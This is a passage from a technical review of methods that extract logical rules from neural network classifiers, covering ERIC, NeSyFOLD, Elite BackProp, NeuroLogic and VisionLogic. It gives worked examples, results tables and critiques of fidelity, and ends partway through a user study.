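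Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023), in *NeSyFOLD*, use the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which gives more weight to concentrated activity. A map with a single value of 4 and a map with sixteen values of 0.25 both have an L1 norm of 4, but their L2 norms are 4 and 1. Townsend and colleagues had found in preliminary tests that L1 gave ERIC higher fidelity. NeSyFOLD's threshold also takes account of how much a channel varies:

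θ(k) = 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation.

For a channel with a mean norm of 10, the threshold is 8.8 if the standard deviation is 4 and 13 if it is 10. A channel whose responses vary widely must therefore exceed its mean to count as active, while a steadier one can fall slightly below it. The user chooses the weights, here 0.6 and 0.7.

### ERIC's decision trees

ERIC works on an already trained network. The user picks a starting layer, and the rules replace everything after it. Townsend and colleagues pair the truth values of each training image with the network's prediction, because the rules serve as a surrogate for the network.

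ERIC takes its rules from a decision tree. Each step splits the images on the channel that leaves the least mixed groups, as measured by the Gini index. This index is one minus the sum of the squared class shares, so a group that is half street and half forest scores 0.5, and a group with a single class scores 0. Splitting stops at a set depth, or when a branch would hold less than 1% of the images at the node above it. If two rules differ only in whether one literal is negated, as in A ∧ B → C and A ∧ ¬B → C, ERIC merges them into A → C.

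Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on five kinds of road scene from Places365, a large collection of scene photographs. They trained a VGG-16 from scratch for each of the ten possible combinations of three kinds. They tried starting layers from the eighth convolutional layer to the thirteenth, which is the last. Accuracy and fidelity generally rose towards the later layers, with an extra peak at the tenth. The tenth and thirteenth layers both feed into pooling, and ERIC uses the pooled values, so pooling before the threshold may help. ERIC can also produce rules for several layers and chain them, but accuracy fell with each added layer and the rule set grew exponentially.

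The best setting was the thirteenth layer with a tree depth of five. These are four of the ten results on test images, where size is the total number of conditions in all the rules:

| Road scenes | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Channels used | Rules | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, forest, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 33 | 25 | 127 |
| Desert, forest, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 48 | 36 | 196 |
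| Forest, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 56 | 34 | 185 |
| Driveway, forest, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 47 | 33 | 181 |

Averaged over the ten combinations, the rules were about ten percentage points less accurate than the network on validation images. The near-tie in accuracy for desert, forest and highway doesn't show that the rules imitate the network perfectly. Each is wrong on about 18.5% of the images, so they could disagree on up to about 37% if their errors fall on different images. Townsend and colleagues plot fidelity only as averages. The ERIC fidelity figures that Padalkar and colleagues quote from this paper and a later one range from 89% for bathrooms and bedrooms to 39% for ten indoor scenes.

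One extracted rule is LW ∧ ¬SG → street. Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten training images with the highest norm for each channel and named LW "crowd" and SG "grass". The rule therefore predicts a street when there are people and no grass, which is sensible only because the alternatives are desert roads and forest roads. Another rule predicts a desert road if the grass channel is active and three tree channels are not. Both this rule and the network misclassified a forest road with few trees and a grassy verge. The paper shows three such shared mistakes, which make the rules more plausible as a description of the network, but three selected images are not enough to estimate how often the rules and the network fail together. Some channel names were also little more than guesses, such as "grey" and "TreesMisc", the latter chosen because the channel's images had no obvious common feature.

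### Editing the rules for chest X-rays

Medical images gave ERIC a harder audience, since a doctor can object to a rule that predicts well for an irrelevant reason. Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022), in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied it to networks that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and COVID-19. Limiting rules to three literals was enough for high fidelity:

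| Condition | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

One of the COVID-19 rules relied on a channel that responded to the greyness of the whole image. The COVID-19 images came from a different collection than the healthy ones, so greyness may have identified the source, and the rule was a useful warning about the data. However, the network may not have needed this channel. It belonged to a cluster of channels with no recognisable anatomical meaning, and switching off that cluster barely changed the accuracy of the COVID-19 networks.

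In *From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024), an experienced medical professional reviewed the rules for pleural effusion. A separate detection model had located nine anatomical regions in each X-ray, and a channel received a region's name if its activity overlapped with that region often enough. Of the five channels in the original rules, one corresponded to the upper part of the central chest, one to the outline of the heart, two to the right collarbone and one to no region. The reviewer found no meaningful connection between effusion and the last three. The new rule set left them out and added two channels for the areas where airways and blood vessels enter the left and right lungs.

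| Rule set | Sensitivity | Specificity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| After the review | 93.0% | 96.5% | 97.0% |
| After the review, with another heart channel | 92.0% | 97.0% | 96.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of effusion cases that the rules detect, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that they classify as healthy. The figures apparently come from the training images, because the validation set had only 40 images per class, which allows only multiples of 2.5% and so rules out 96.5%.

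The edit changed only the rules, so the network still processed the collarbone channels as before. Three rule sets with partly different channels also fitted the network almost equally well. High fidelity therefore doesn't identify one set of channels as the basis for the network's decisions, and choosing among these rule sets on medical grounds shows what a doctor finds reasonable.

Ngan and colleagues tested the network itself by muting channels, or setting their outputs to zero. They call these tests permutation evaluations, although they are ablations and involve no shuffling. In the 2022 work, accuracy held up with 60 to 70% of channels muted at random. Muting the channels of any single anatomical cluster did not reduce the effusion networks to chance accuracy, but muting the clusters for the central chest and for the angle between heart and diaphragm together did. Each of these two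 clusters apparently makes up for the loss of the other. This is evidence of interaction in the sense of a joint effect, but only between whole clusters and on accuracy rather than the class score. No rule in the tree expresses this interaction.

The 2024 tests asked how much the nameable channels contribute:

| Channels left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 96.2% |
| Those with an anatomical region (19% of channels) | 94.3% |
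| Those without one (81%) | 93.0% |
| Those for the four regions in the reviewed rules | 92.0% |
| Those for the collarbones and the outer lower corners of the lungs | 54.8% |

Ngan and colleagues emphasise that a fifth of the channels, those with anatomical names, almost suffices, but the other four fifths almost suffice too. Random samples of unnamed channels, equal in number to the named ones, reached only about 78%, so the named channels carry more information each. A tree built from channels that hardly ever matched any region did very badly, with a sensitivity of 48.5% and a specificity of 64.0%. That result covers only the least anatomical channels, so it doesn't justify ignoring unnamed channels in general.

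### Defaults, exceptions and "not" in NeSyFOLD

NeSyFOLD keeps ERIC's general procedure but replaces the tree with FOLD-SE-M, an algorithm that learns default rules with exceptions. The standard example is that something flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin. To learn a default, FOLD-SE-M adds literals to a condition until the condition covers many images of a class and few others. FOLD-SE-M then swaps the roles of the two groups and learns an exception that covers the remaining false matches. Exceptions can also have their own exceptions.

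A setting called the ratio limits how many false matches a default may make for each correct one. At 0.8, the usual value in the NeSyFOLD tests, a default's precision can be as low as 56% before its exceptions are applied. For ten indoor scenes, Padalkar and colleagues set the ratio to 10, which allows a precision of 9%, so a default can be badly misleading when read without its exceptions.

One published rule set separates bedrooms from bathrooms. With S for a channel named after sinks, walls and toilets, and ab1 and ab2 for the exceptions, its opening rule is

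bedroom ← not S, not ab1, not ab2

ab1 ← not bed1, wall4, not bed3

ab2 ← wall3, not wall2.

The "not" is negation as failure, meaning that "not X" is true whenever the program can't derive X. For a channel, this happens when its norm is at or below the threshold. For an exception, it happens when at least one of the exception's conditions fails. Written out in full, the rule is

¬S ∧ (bed1 ∨ ¬wall4 ∨ bed3) ∧ (¬wall3 ∨ wall2) → bedroom,

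which expands to six conjunctions in disjunctive normal form. One of them is ¬S ∧ ¬wall4 ∧ ¬wall3, so an image in which every channel is below its threshold counts as a bedroom without any sign of a bed. This works well enough when the only alternative is a bathroom. It also means that "not S" is no evidence that the network looked for a sink and failed to find one.

The rules form an ordered list. In another published list for the same two rooms, "bathroom if not bed3" comes directly before "bedroom if not bed3", so the later rule can never apply. Nested exceptions make longer lists even harder to read. A list for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, learned from a network without sparse training, has twelve class rules and fourteen exceptions, and the conditions of its first kitchen rule involve four levels of exceptions. For a single image, a logic interpreter called s(CASP) can print the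 chain of conditions that led to the answer, so the reader doesn't have to work through the whole list.

### Naming and grouping the channels

The raw rules contain only channel numbers. Townsend and colleagues named them by eye, which takes a long time, and NeSyFOLD automates the job with photographs in which people have marked every pixel with the object it belongs to. For each channel in the rules, the algorithm

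1. finds the ten marked photographs with the highest norm,
2. enlarges the feature map and keeps only the part of each photograph where the channel is active,
3. calculates what share of that part each object fills, and adds up the shares over the ten photographs,
4. rescales the totals and names the channel after the top object and any others within a chosen margin of it.

If a channel scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for doors and 0.1 for drawers, a margin of 0.1 gives the name "cabinets1_door1". The numbers distinguish channels that would otherwise share a name, such as the twelve "bed" channels in the unsparsified rules for three rooms. Padalkar and colleagues call the score in step 3 intersection over union, but their formula divides by the active area alone, so a wall that fills most of the active area will score highly even if the channel responds to only a small part of the wall.

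They checked the names by hand on test images that the rules classified correctly. A name passed if at least one of its objects was visible in the active area. The pass rate necessarily rose with the margin, because a wider margin adds objects to the name and any one of them is enough for it to pass. Names for channels trained with Elite BackProp, a sparse-training method described below, passed more often and contained fewer objects.

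Several channels often respond to the same thing, and a rule learner may use any of them. The NeSyFOLD-Group variant groups such channels before learning the rules. It compares feature maps by cosine similarity, which depends on the pattern of high and low values but not on their overall size. For example, the maps (0.9, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2) and (1.8, 0.2, 0.0, 0.4) have the maximum similarity of 1. The rule sets are smaller than those of the basic version, but each condition now refers to a group and no longer identifies which channel was active.

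### How NeSyFOLD compared with ERIC

The 2023 comparison covers scenes from Places and 43 kinds of German traffic sign. Each cell gives percentage fidelity, percentage accuracy and size.

| Classes | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 89, 89, 52 | 93, 92, 28 | 93, 92, 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 82, 81, 118 | 85, 84, 49 | 87, 86, 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | –, 90, 127 | 94, 92, 26 | 92, 91, 7 |
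| Desert road, driveway, highway | –, 75, 176 | 83, 79, 60 | 82, 78, 23 |
| Five rooms | 65, 63, 171 | 67, 64, 131 | 70, 67, 30 |
| Ten indoor scenes | 39, 36, 208 | 46, 42, 131 | 49, 44, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 73, 73, 626 | 75, 75, 418 | 85, 85, 99 |

ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its scores from the earlier papers. For the road scenes, at least, those scores come from weaker networks than NeSyFOLD's. ERIC's networks were trained from scratch, while NeSyFOLD's started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. On desert roads, driveways and highways, ERIC's network was 83.6% accurate and its rules scored 8.6 points lower, while NeSyFOLD's network was 89% accurate and its rules scored 10 points lower. NeSyFOLD's rules were therefore more accurate on these scenes, but ERIC's lost less accuracy relative to its own network.

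The average fidelities of 70% for ERIC and 78% for NeSyFOLD also overstate the difference, because ERIC's average leaves out two of the easier tasks. On the five tasks with figures for both, the averages are 70% and 73%. NeSyFOLD's rule sets are also smaller, and this advantage is much larger and more consistent. Part of it comes from the notation, since exceptions express several conjunctions in a few lines, but a drop from 127 conditions to 26 also leaves a reader with far fewer channels to interpret.

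Both systems perform worse as the number of similar classes grows. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this to binarisation, because more classes involve more channels and thresholding each channel loses information.

### Training channels for binarisation

Converting channel norms to true or false can discard information that the network uses. Suppose a network classifies an image as "bedroom" when 2a₁ + a₂ exceeds 3, where a₁ and a₂ are the norms of two channels, and each norm becomes true if it exceeds 1. An image with norms of 1.6 and 0.2 scores 3.4 and is classified as a bedroom. An image with norms of 1.1 and 0.2 scores 2.4 and is not. Both become (true, false), so any rules over these values classify the two images the same way and fail to match the network on one of them. Ordinary training does not discourage such cases, because the later layers use the exact values.

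One remedy is to have fewer channels that matter. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, in *Elite BackProp*, proposed a training penalty in 2021 that leaves each class with a small "elite" of K strongly responding channels. During training, the method keeps a running total of each channel's activation on each class, and the K channels with the highest totals are the class's elite. Every other channel incurs a penalty when it is active on an image of that class:

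penalty = activation × (channel's total for the class / total of the K-th elite channel).

With K = 2 and channel totals of 10, 8, 6 and 1, the penalty per unit of activation is zero for the two elite channels, 0.75 for the third and about 0.13 for the fourth. The penalty is strongest for the channels ranked just below the elite, so a gap opens between the elite and the rest. Training minimises the usual classification error plus this penalty multiplied by a small weight.

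Elite BackProp raises the fidelity of a decision tree, but its clearer benefit is shorter rules. On three kinds of road scene, fidelity rose from 82.4% to 89.9%, the number of channels in the rules fell from 44 to 12, and the network's own accuracy rose from 87.5% to 89.5%. On six kinds of animal, fidelity rose from 57.7% to 72.7% and the number of channels fell from 54 to 26. A rival method that keeps only the strongest activations in a layer reached nearly the same fidelity on the animals, 71.2%, but used 48 channels.

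Elite BackProp still leaves the remaining activations continuous. Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, therefore train the channels towards 0 and 1 directly. They assign K channels to each class, and these have a target of 1 on images of that class while all others have a target of 0. The channel's value is

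v = 1 / (1 + e^−(norm − threshold)),

which is above one half when the norm exceeds the threshold and below it otherwise. A loss term penalises the distance from the target. With a target of 1, a value of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a value of 0.5 costs 0.69, while a value of 0.9 where the target is 0 costs 2.30. After training, NeSyFOLD rounds the values and learns rules as before.

The experiments compared five ways of applying this loss on the same seven tasks. The averages, with Elite BackProp as the baseline, are:

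| Training | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 90% | 78% | 80% | 36 |
| New loss after 50 epochs of ordinary training | 90% | 77% | 79% | 30 |
| New loss from the start, strongest channels assigned | 89% | 86% | 87% | 24 |
| New loss from the start, random channels assigned | 90% | 87% | 87% | 17 |
| Random channels, no thresholds | 81% | 61% | 60% | 12 |
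| Random channels, no classification loss | 26% | 79% | 24% | 14 |

Leaving out the thresholds fails because a norm is never negative, so v can't fall below one half and no channel can reach its target of 0. The random assignment gave the best overall result and supersedes the earlier scores of ERIC and NeSyFOLD on these tasks. In their July 2026 review, Sawant and Krejčí still present NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp, and credit it with cutting the size of rule sets by more than 60% in many cases. The 2025 method roughly halves the size again.

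The accuracy gap between the network and the rules averaged three points but varied widely. With two or three classes, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network. With five room classes, the rules reached 75% and the network 85%. With ten indoor scene classes, the rules reached 61% and the network 69%.

### Whether the rules still explain the original network

All these training methods change the network's weights, so the rules describe the resulting network and may not apply to a model already in use. Similar accuracy is weak evidence that they apply to both, since the two networks may misclassify different images. The X-ray studies have the same limitation because their networks were trained with Elite BackProp. Townsend and colleagues noted a related drawback in 2020, that building networks to be explainable narrows the range of solutions searched, which may make it harder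 to discover anything new in them.

The 2025 results strengthen the objection. In the best variant, the experimenters randomly choose, before training, which channels will represent "bedroom". A rule that links one of those channels to bedrooms partly recovers that choice, and reveals little about what the channels would represent in an ordinary network.

In the variant without a classification loss, the network never learned to classify and was right about as often as chance, yet the rules reached 79% accuracy with a fidelity of 24%. Rules trained to copy that network's answers could not have done so well, so FOLD-SE-M must have learned from the photographs' true labels. Padalkar and colleagues accept that this rule set is a stand-alone model that doesn't follow the network. The result shows that a good rule-based classifier can be built from a network's channels even when the network makes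 no competent decision for the rules to explain.

The objection is much weaker if the rules themselves make the decisions. NeSyFOLD's combined model already works this way. Its convolutional layers supply truth values, and the rules replace everything after them. *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* extended this approach to transformers in 2025. It trains a layer of sparse, nearly binary features, applies FOLD-SE-M and uses the resulting rules as the classifier, with an accuracy 5.14% better than that of the standard transformer. The rules then describe exactly how the model gets from features to class, but they don't explain how the network produces the features.

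## Rules built from the activation patterns of each class

ERIC and NeSyFOLD binarise every channel in a layer and let a rule learner choose among them. Other methods first pick a short list of channels for each class, then build rules from the on-off patterns these channels show in examples of the class. A channel left off the list can't appear in any rule, so the rules depend heavily on how the method selects channels. NeuroLogic picks channels whose activity distinguishes the class, while others pick channels that contribute to the class score.

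### Choosing channels by purity

NeuroLogic works on any layer that gives one number per neuron for each example. In a convolutional network, this could be a summary of each feature map. For every pair of neuron and class, the algorithm tries the observed activations as thresholds and calculates the purity of each:

purity(t) = share of the class with activation ≥ t + share of all other examples with activation < t.

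Suppose a channel reaches 0.5 in 80 of 100 bedroom photographs and in 30 of 300 others. Its purity at that threshold is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7. If it reaches 0.3 in 95 of the bedroom photographs and 120 of the others, its purity at 0.3 is 0.95 + 0.6 = 1.55, so 0.5 is the better threshold. A channel unrelated to the class has a purity of about 1, and one that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2.

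The algorithm keeps the best threshold for each pair of neuron and class, then selects the neurons with the highest purity for each class (15 in the main experiment). Each selected neuron becomes a predicate, a statement that is true when the neuron's activation reaches the threshold. The same neuron can have different thresholds for different classes.

A predicate with high purity can still be a poor rule on its own, because purity ignores how rare a class is. With 1,000 equally common classes, a predicate that is true for 90% of bedrooms and false for 90% of everything else has a purity of 1.8, but fewer than 1% of the images that satisfy it are bedrooms. Only a combination of predicates can narrow the images down far enough.

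### One conjunction for each observed pattern

Take four predicates for "bedroom", p1 to p4, and eight training photographs, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

| Bedrooms: p1 p2 p3 p4 | Other rooms: p1 p2 p3 p4 |
|---|---|
| 1 1 0 1 | 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 1 0 |

NeuroLogic's starting formula has one conjunction for each distinct pattern in the class:

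(p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p3 ∧ p4) ∨ (p1 ∧ p2 ∧ ¬p3 ∧ ¬p4) ∨ (p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p3 ∧ ¬p4) ∨ (¬p1 ∧ ¬p2 ∧ p3 ∧ p4).

The formula classifies all eight photographs correctly. But no training bedroom had the pattern 1 1 1 1, so the formula rejects a new bedroom with that pattern, even though every predicate chosen as a sign of a bedroom is true for it.

The problem grows quickly with the number of predicates. Fifteen predicates allow 32,768 patterns. Even if each predicate were true for 90% of the class, independently of the others, only about 21% of examples would have all fifteen true, and the rest would be spread over many patterns. At the extreme, the formula becomes a lookup table of the training set. It then fits the training data perfectly regardless of what the network computes, so testing it on training examples can't measure its quality.

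Pruning makes the formula more general by dropping literals. In the toy example, dropping literals for as long as the formula still excludes all four other rooms can leave

(p1 ∧ p2) ∨ (p3 ∧ p4).

This formula accepts the new bedroom. It also accepts 0 1 1 1 and 1 0 1 1, which occur in neither column, so pruning amounts to a guess about unseen patterns. Other prunings were possible, such as shortening the first conjunction to p1 ∧ p4, which also excludes every other room.

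### NeuroLogic's results on tweets

NeuroLogic's tests used text and tables of data instead of photographs. The small benchmarks included telescope measurements, breast cancer records and an artificial logic problem. The main test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, trained to classify tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. The network's accuracy was 80.59%. These are the results for the pruned rules at each layer, with the conjunctions added up over the four emotions:

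| Layer | Rule accuracy | Conjunctions | Average literals per conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9% | 240 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 226 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 62.8% | 280 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 66.9% | 245 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 78.9% | 149 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 80.6% | 114 | 4.7 |

Pruning cut the conjunctions from 15 literals to about five. At the last layer, the rules were as accurate as the network. Average purity rose from 1.1 in the first layer to 1.8 in the last, so the later predicates were much more closely related to the emotions. The top five predicates were often enough. In the first two layers, adding more reduced accuracy, which the developers attributed to noisy predicates that introduce spurious patterns. One would expect this drop in accuracy from a formula that memorises.

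The pruned rules rarely contained negations. NeuroLogic's developers infer that the neurons work as selective filters, each responding to particular inputs. But the method for selecting neurons already favours rules without negations, because its purity formula counts only high activations as evidence for a class. A neuron that is inactive on sad tweets and active on all others has a purity of only about 1 for "sad", so it isn't selected and its inactivity can't appear in the rules.

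To make the predicates readable, NeuroLogic masks one word at a time and records which words switch a predicate off when masked. The top rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "i" in the first two layers, but on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression" in the last layer. A list of words found this way detected sad tweets better than an existing emotion dictionary, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and coverage) of 0.499 against 0.297. The score is still modest, which suggests that much of what the rules capture is lost when neurons are translated into words. Some of the words also have very little evidence to support them. For example, "heyday" was listed for several joy neurons in layer 5, but masking it switched one of them off only once.

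### Decision modes in 2018

Purity depends only on activations and class labels, so a channel can have a purity of 2 even if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. An earlier paper, *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018), instead started from each channel's contribution to the class score.

In networks such as VGG-16, the layers after the last convolutional layer compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero. For any one image, a particular set of units stays above zero, and with that set fixed the score is a linear function of the channel values. Reducing each feature map to one number x gives the approximation

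score ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + b,

where the weight g is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the channel's activation. The product gx is the channel's contribution. The weights differ between images because different units are above zero. Joint effects enter at this point, since the activity of one channel can change which units are on and with them the weight of another channel.

Zhang and colleagues grouped images with similar weights into "decision modes". A network might recognise standing birds mainly by the head and flying birds mainly by the wings, which would be two modes. The algorithm starts with a separate mode for each image of the class and gradually merges them. Weights of (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and are good candidates for merging into (0.71, 0.71, 0), while (0, 0, 1) has a similarity of 0 with both. For each merged mode,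 the algorithm also selects a subset of channels that still predicts the score well. Merging stops when the benefit of having fewer modes no longer outweighs the reduced ability to tell the class apart from other images.

The result is a tree with broad modes near the top and individual images as leaves. Each mode is a weighted sum over selected channels, so it describes how much each channel contributes. Unlike ERIC's trees, this tree doesn't test whether channels are active. Its modes contain no thresholds or "and", so they give no logical condition for the class.

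The method also required changes to the network. Zhang and colleagues added a convolutional layer and trained its filters to respond to a single object part each, then labelled the parts by hand or from annotated images. They trained separate networks to distinguish one kind of animal from random images. For VGG-16 and 30 kinds of animal, the network's average accuracy was 96.7%, and the trees gave these results:

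| Level of the tree | Average number of modes | Match with each image's own contributions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 4.8 | 0.23 | 94.4% |
| 5th | 31.6 | 0.30 | 89.0% |
| 10th | 69.1 | 0.36 | 88.7% |
| 50th | 236.5 | 0.52 | 88.6% |
| 100th | 402.1 | 0.65 | 88.7% |
| Leaves | one per image | 1.00 | 87.8% |

The match measures the overlap between the contributions given by the mode and those calculated for the image itself. It is 1.00 at the leaves because each leaf copies the weights of its own image. The broadest modes classified most accurately but described the individual contributions worst. Zhang and colleagues say accuracy falls because the method focuses on what images of the class have in common and makes little use of other images. The table is early evidence that a surrogate can classify almost as well as the network while poorly describing what each channel contributed.

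They also compared the estimated contributions with an ablation, in which they removed the activity of all filters for one body part of a bird and measured how much the score changed. At the second level, the estimates were off by an average of 1.3% of the mean score. This supports the estimates for single parts, but removing parts one at a time can't show whether two of them have a joint effect.

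### Reproducing a prediction from a few channels

*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the approximation by working only at the last step of the network, where each class score is a weighted sum of the features. In ResNet-50, these features are the averages of the 2,048 final feature maps, so each feature corresponds to one channel. The method sorts the features by their contribution to the predicted class, adds them one at a time to the scores of all classes, and stops as soon as the predicted class has the highest score.

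Take a photograph that the network classifies as a bedroom, with three channels and "kitchen" as the only alternative:

| Channel | Activation | Contribution to bedroom | Contribution to kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The method selects channel 1 first, but with that channel alone, kitchen still scores higher, at 2.4 to bedroom's 2.0. Adding channel 2 raises bedroom to 3.6 and kitchen to 2.6, so the prediction is "bedroom" and the method stops with channels 1 and 2 selected.

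If every other channel were zero, the last layer would still predict the same class. The selected set is therefore sufficient, but not necessarily the smallest. Channel 2 alone would have been enough here, with scores of 1.6 and 0.2, and channel 1 contributes more to the kitchen score than to the other class's score. Sorting the channels by the difference between the two classes would have put channel 2 first.

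The procedure also does not show that the selected channels are necessary. If an image has several strong channels for the same class, the network might still predict that class without the one that VisionLogic selects.

For each class, Geng and colleagues then turn every feature selected in at least one training image into a predicate. Its threshold is the lowest activation among the images of the class where the method selected it. Transformers also have features with negative values, and for those the method uses the highest such activation and counts the predicate as true at or below it. The experiments used more than 1.1 million correctly classified ImageNet images for each of four networks, two convolutional (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt) and two transformers (ViT and Swin). All numbers in this table except the feature counts are medians:

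| Network | Features | Predicates per class | Active per image | Selected per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1,024 | 81 | 9 | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 768 | 95 | 7 | 3 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 133 | 15 | 7 |

In at least half of the ResNet images, a single channel is enough to reproduce the prediction, so there is no combination of channels for a rule to describe in those images, at least at this layer.

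Many predicates are active far more often than the method selects their features. In one ConvNeXt class, a predicate was active in 93.0% of images, but its feature was among those selected in only 9.3%. This is partly because each threshold is the lowest activation at which the method selected the channel. If the method selects a channel in three images, at activations of 5, 4 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.8. The predicate is then active in an image where the channel's activation is 1, even though that is far weaker than in most of the images where the method selected it. With over a thousand images per class, one unusual image can make a predicate true in almost all of them.

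The same choice makes the thresholds look stable on new images. Among the selected features in validation images that had a predicate for the class, between 97.4% and 98.9% met the threshold from training. A very low threshold would also score well on this test, because the test doesn't measure how often the predicate is true for other classes.

### Activation compared with contribution

Selecting channels by activation can favour one that has no effect on the network's output. Selecting by contribution can also mislead, because it can favour a channel that doesn't help to separate the classes. Suppose a channel has the same high activation in every image and adds 3 points to the scores for both "bedroom" and "kitchen". Its purity is 1 and it doesn't affect which class wins, yet it may come first in a list sorted by contribution.

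Features shared by many classes are common. In 534 of the 1,000 classes, VisionLogic selected the same ConvNeXt feature in at least 1% of the images. Such a feature may well contribute to the score, but its presence alone doesn't distinguish those classes. Purity takes other classes into account when it sets a threshold, while VisionLogic's thresholds depend only on images of the class itself.

Contributions are easiest to calculate at the last layer, where they are exact and additive but reveal the least about interactions. In earlier layers, calculating them requires gradients that are valid only near a particular image. Purity is as easy to calculate in the first layer as in the last, but at any depth it measures only association with the class. A sensible method might combine the two criteria by keeping only channels that both distinguish the class and raise its score above those of its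 rivals.

### From class rules to explanations of single images

An earlier version of *VisionLogic* combined the predicates into logical rules for whole classes and tested the rules as a classifier on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In this test, coverage was the share of images to which the rules applied, and Geng and colleagues measured fidelity and accuracy on those images only. Multiplying coverage by fidelity gives the share of all images on which the rules reproduced the network's answer:

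| Network | Coverage | Fidelity | Accuracy | Answers reproduced, of all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.5% | 75.4% | 69.3% | 63% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 83.8% | 86.1% | 80.3% | 72% |
| ViT-B | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.7% | 70% |
| Swin-T | 88.6% | 78.6% | 72.8% | 70% |

The rules fail to match the network's answer for between 28% and 37% of images. This is still a respectable result with 1,000 classes, especially since ERIC and NeSyFOLD struggled with ten.

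The latest version has a new subtitle and no longer includes the class rules or these scores. It uses the predicates to describe which features are active and selected in an image whose class the network has already predicted. Geng and colleagues state that the selected features do not assign classes on their own, and the same sequence of features can occur in different classes. The revised method therefore explains individual predictions and provides predicates that someone could use in rules, but it no longer offers a surrogate for the network.

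### Tying predicates to image regions

What remains in both versions is a test of which part of the image keeps a predicate true. For each predicate that is both active and selected, the method

1. makes a heatmap of the regions that affect this feature, using Grad-CAM,
2. draws boxes around the hottest areas and blurs the image inside them,
3. runs the blurred image through the network and checks whether the predicate has become false,
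4. includes cooler areas and tries again if it has not, down to 10% of the maximum heat,
5. repeats the search with another heatmap method, Score-CAM, if Grad-CAM fails.

The first set of boxes that switches the predicate off becomes its explanation. This is stronger evidence than the heatmap alone because the method changes the image and measures the effect. On 100 validation images per network, the search succeeded for 274 of 276 predicates in ViT and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50.

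Geng and colleagues compared the guided search with one that blurred rectangles of similar size and shape at random places. In ResNet-50, the guided search succeeded for 89.9% of predicates and the random search for 81.4%. The successful regions covered a median of 46.3% of the image in the guided search and 60.7% in the random one. Guidance helps, but the test is easy to pass when the blur removes about half of the image. The method also doesn't shrink a box once it has passed, so a large box may contain much that the feature doesn't depend on.

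The size of the box also depends on the threshold. A small disturbance can switch off a predicate whose feature is barely above its threshold, while a feature far above it may stay on even after the blur has removed its main source. The blur also doesn't have to change the predicted class. It connects a region to a predicate, and the separate calculation at the last layer connects that predicate to the class.

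The earlier version reported one ResNet predicate that depended on both the tail and the paws of a squirrel, so that blurring either could switch it off. Other predicates stayed on when any single part of a church or squirrel was hidden and switched off only when the whole object was hidden. A simple sum with a threshold can produce both the apparent "and" in the first case and the apparent "or" in the others. If the tail and the paws each add 2 to a feature, a threshold of 3 requires both and a threshold of 1 requires only one. The apparent logic inside a predicate may therefore result from where the method sets the threshold.

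### The user study

Geng and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people predict a network's output. They recruited participants online, and 465 passed the screening. The study compared VisionLogic with ACE and CRAFT, two established methods for finding visual concepts. Two other groups, called baseline and control, received no concept explanations. Each participant saw only one condition and one pair of animals.

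The study had three rounds, with 5, 10 and 15 training images. Each image came with the network's prediction and, where applicable, the explanation. After each round, participants predicted the network's answer for seven images without explanations. All three methods presented their concepts as boxes on the image, without logical rules, so the study compared which regions the methods chose.

Averaged over the three rounds, participants predicted the network's answer correctly this often:

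| Group | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68% | 89% | 86% |
| Control | 63% | 89% | 80% |
| ACE | 69% | 86% | 80% |
| CRAFT | 61% | 89% | 78% |
| VisionLogic | 85% | 98% | 84% |

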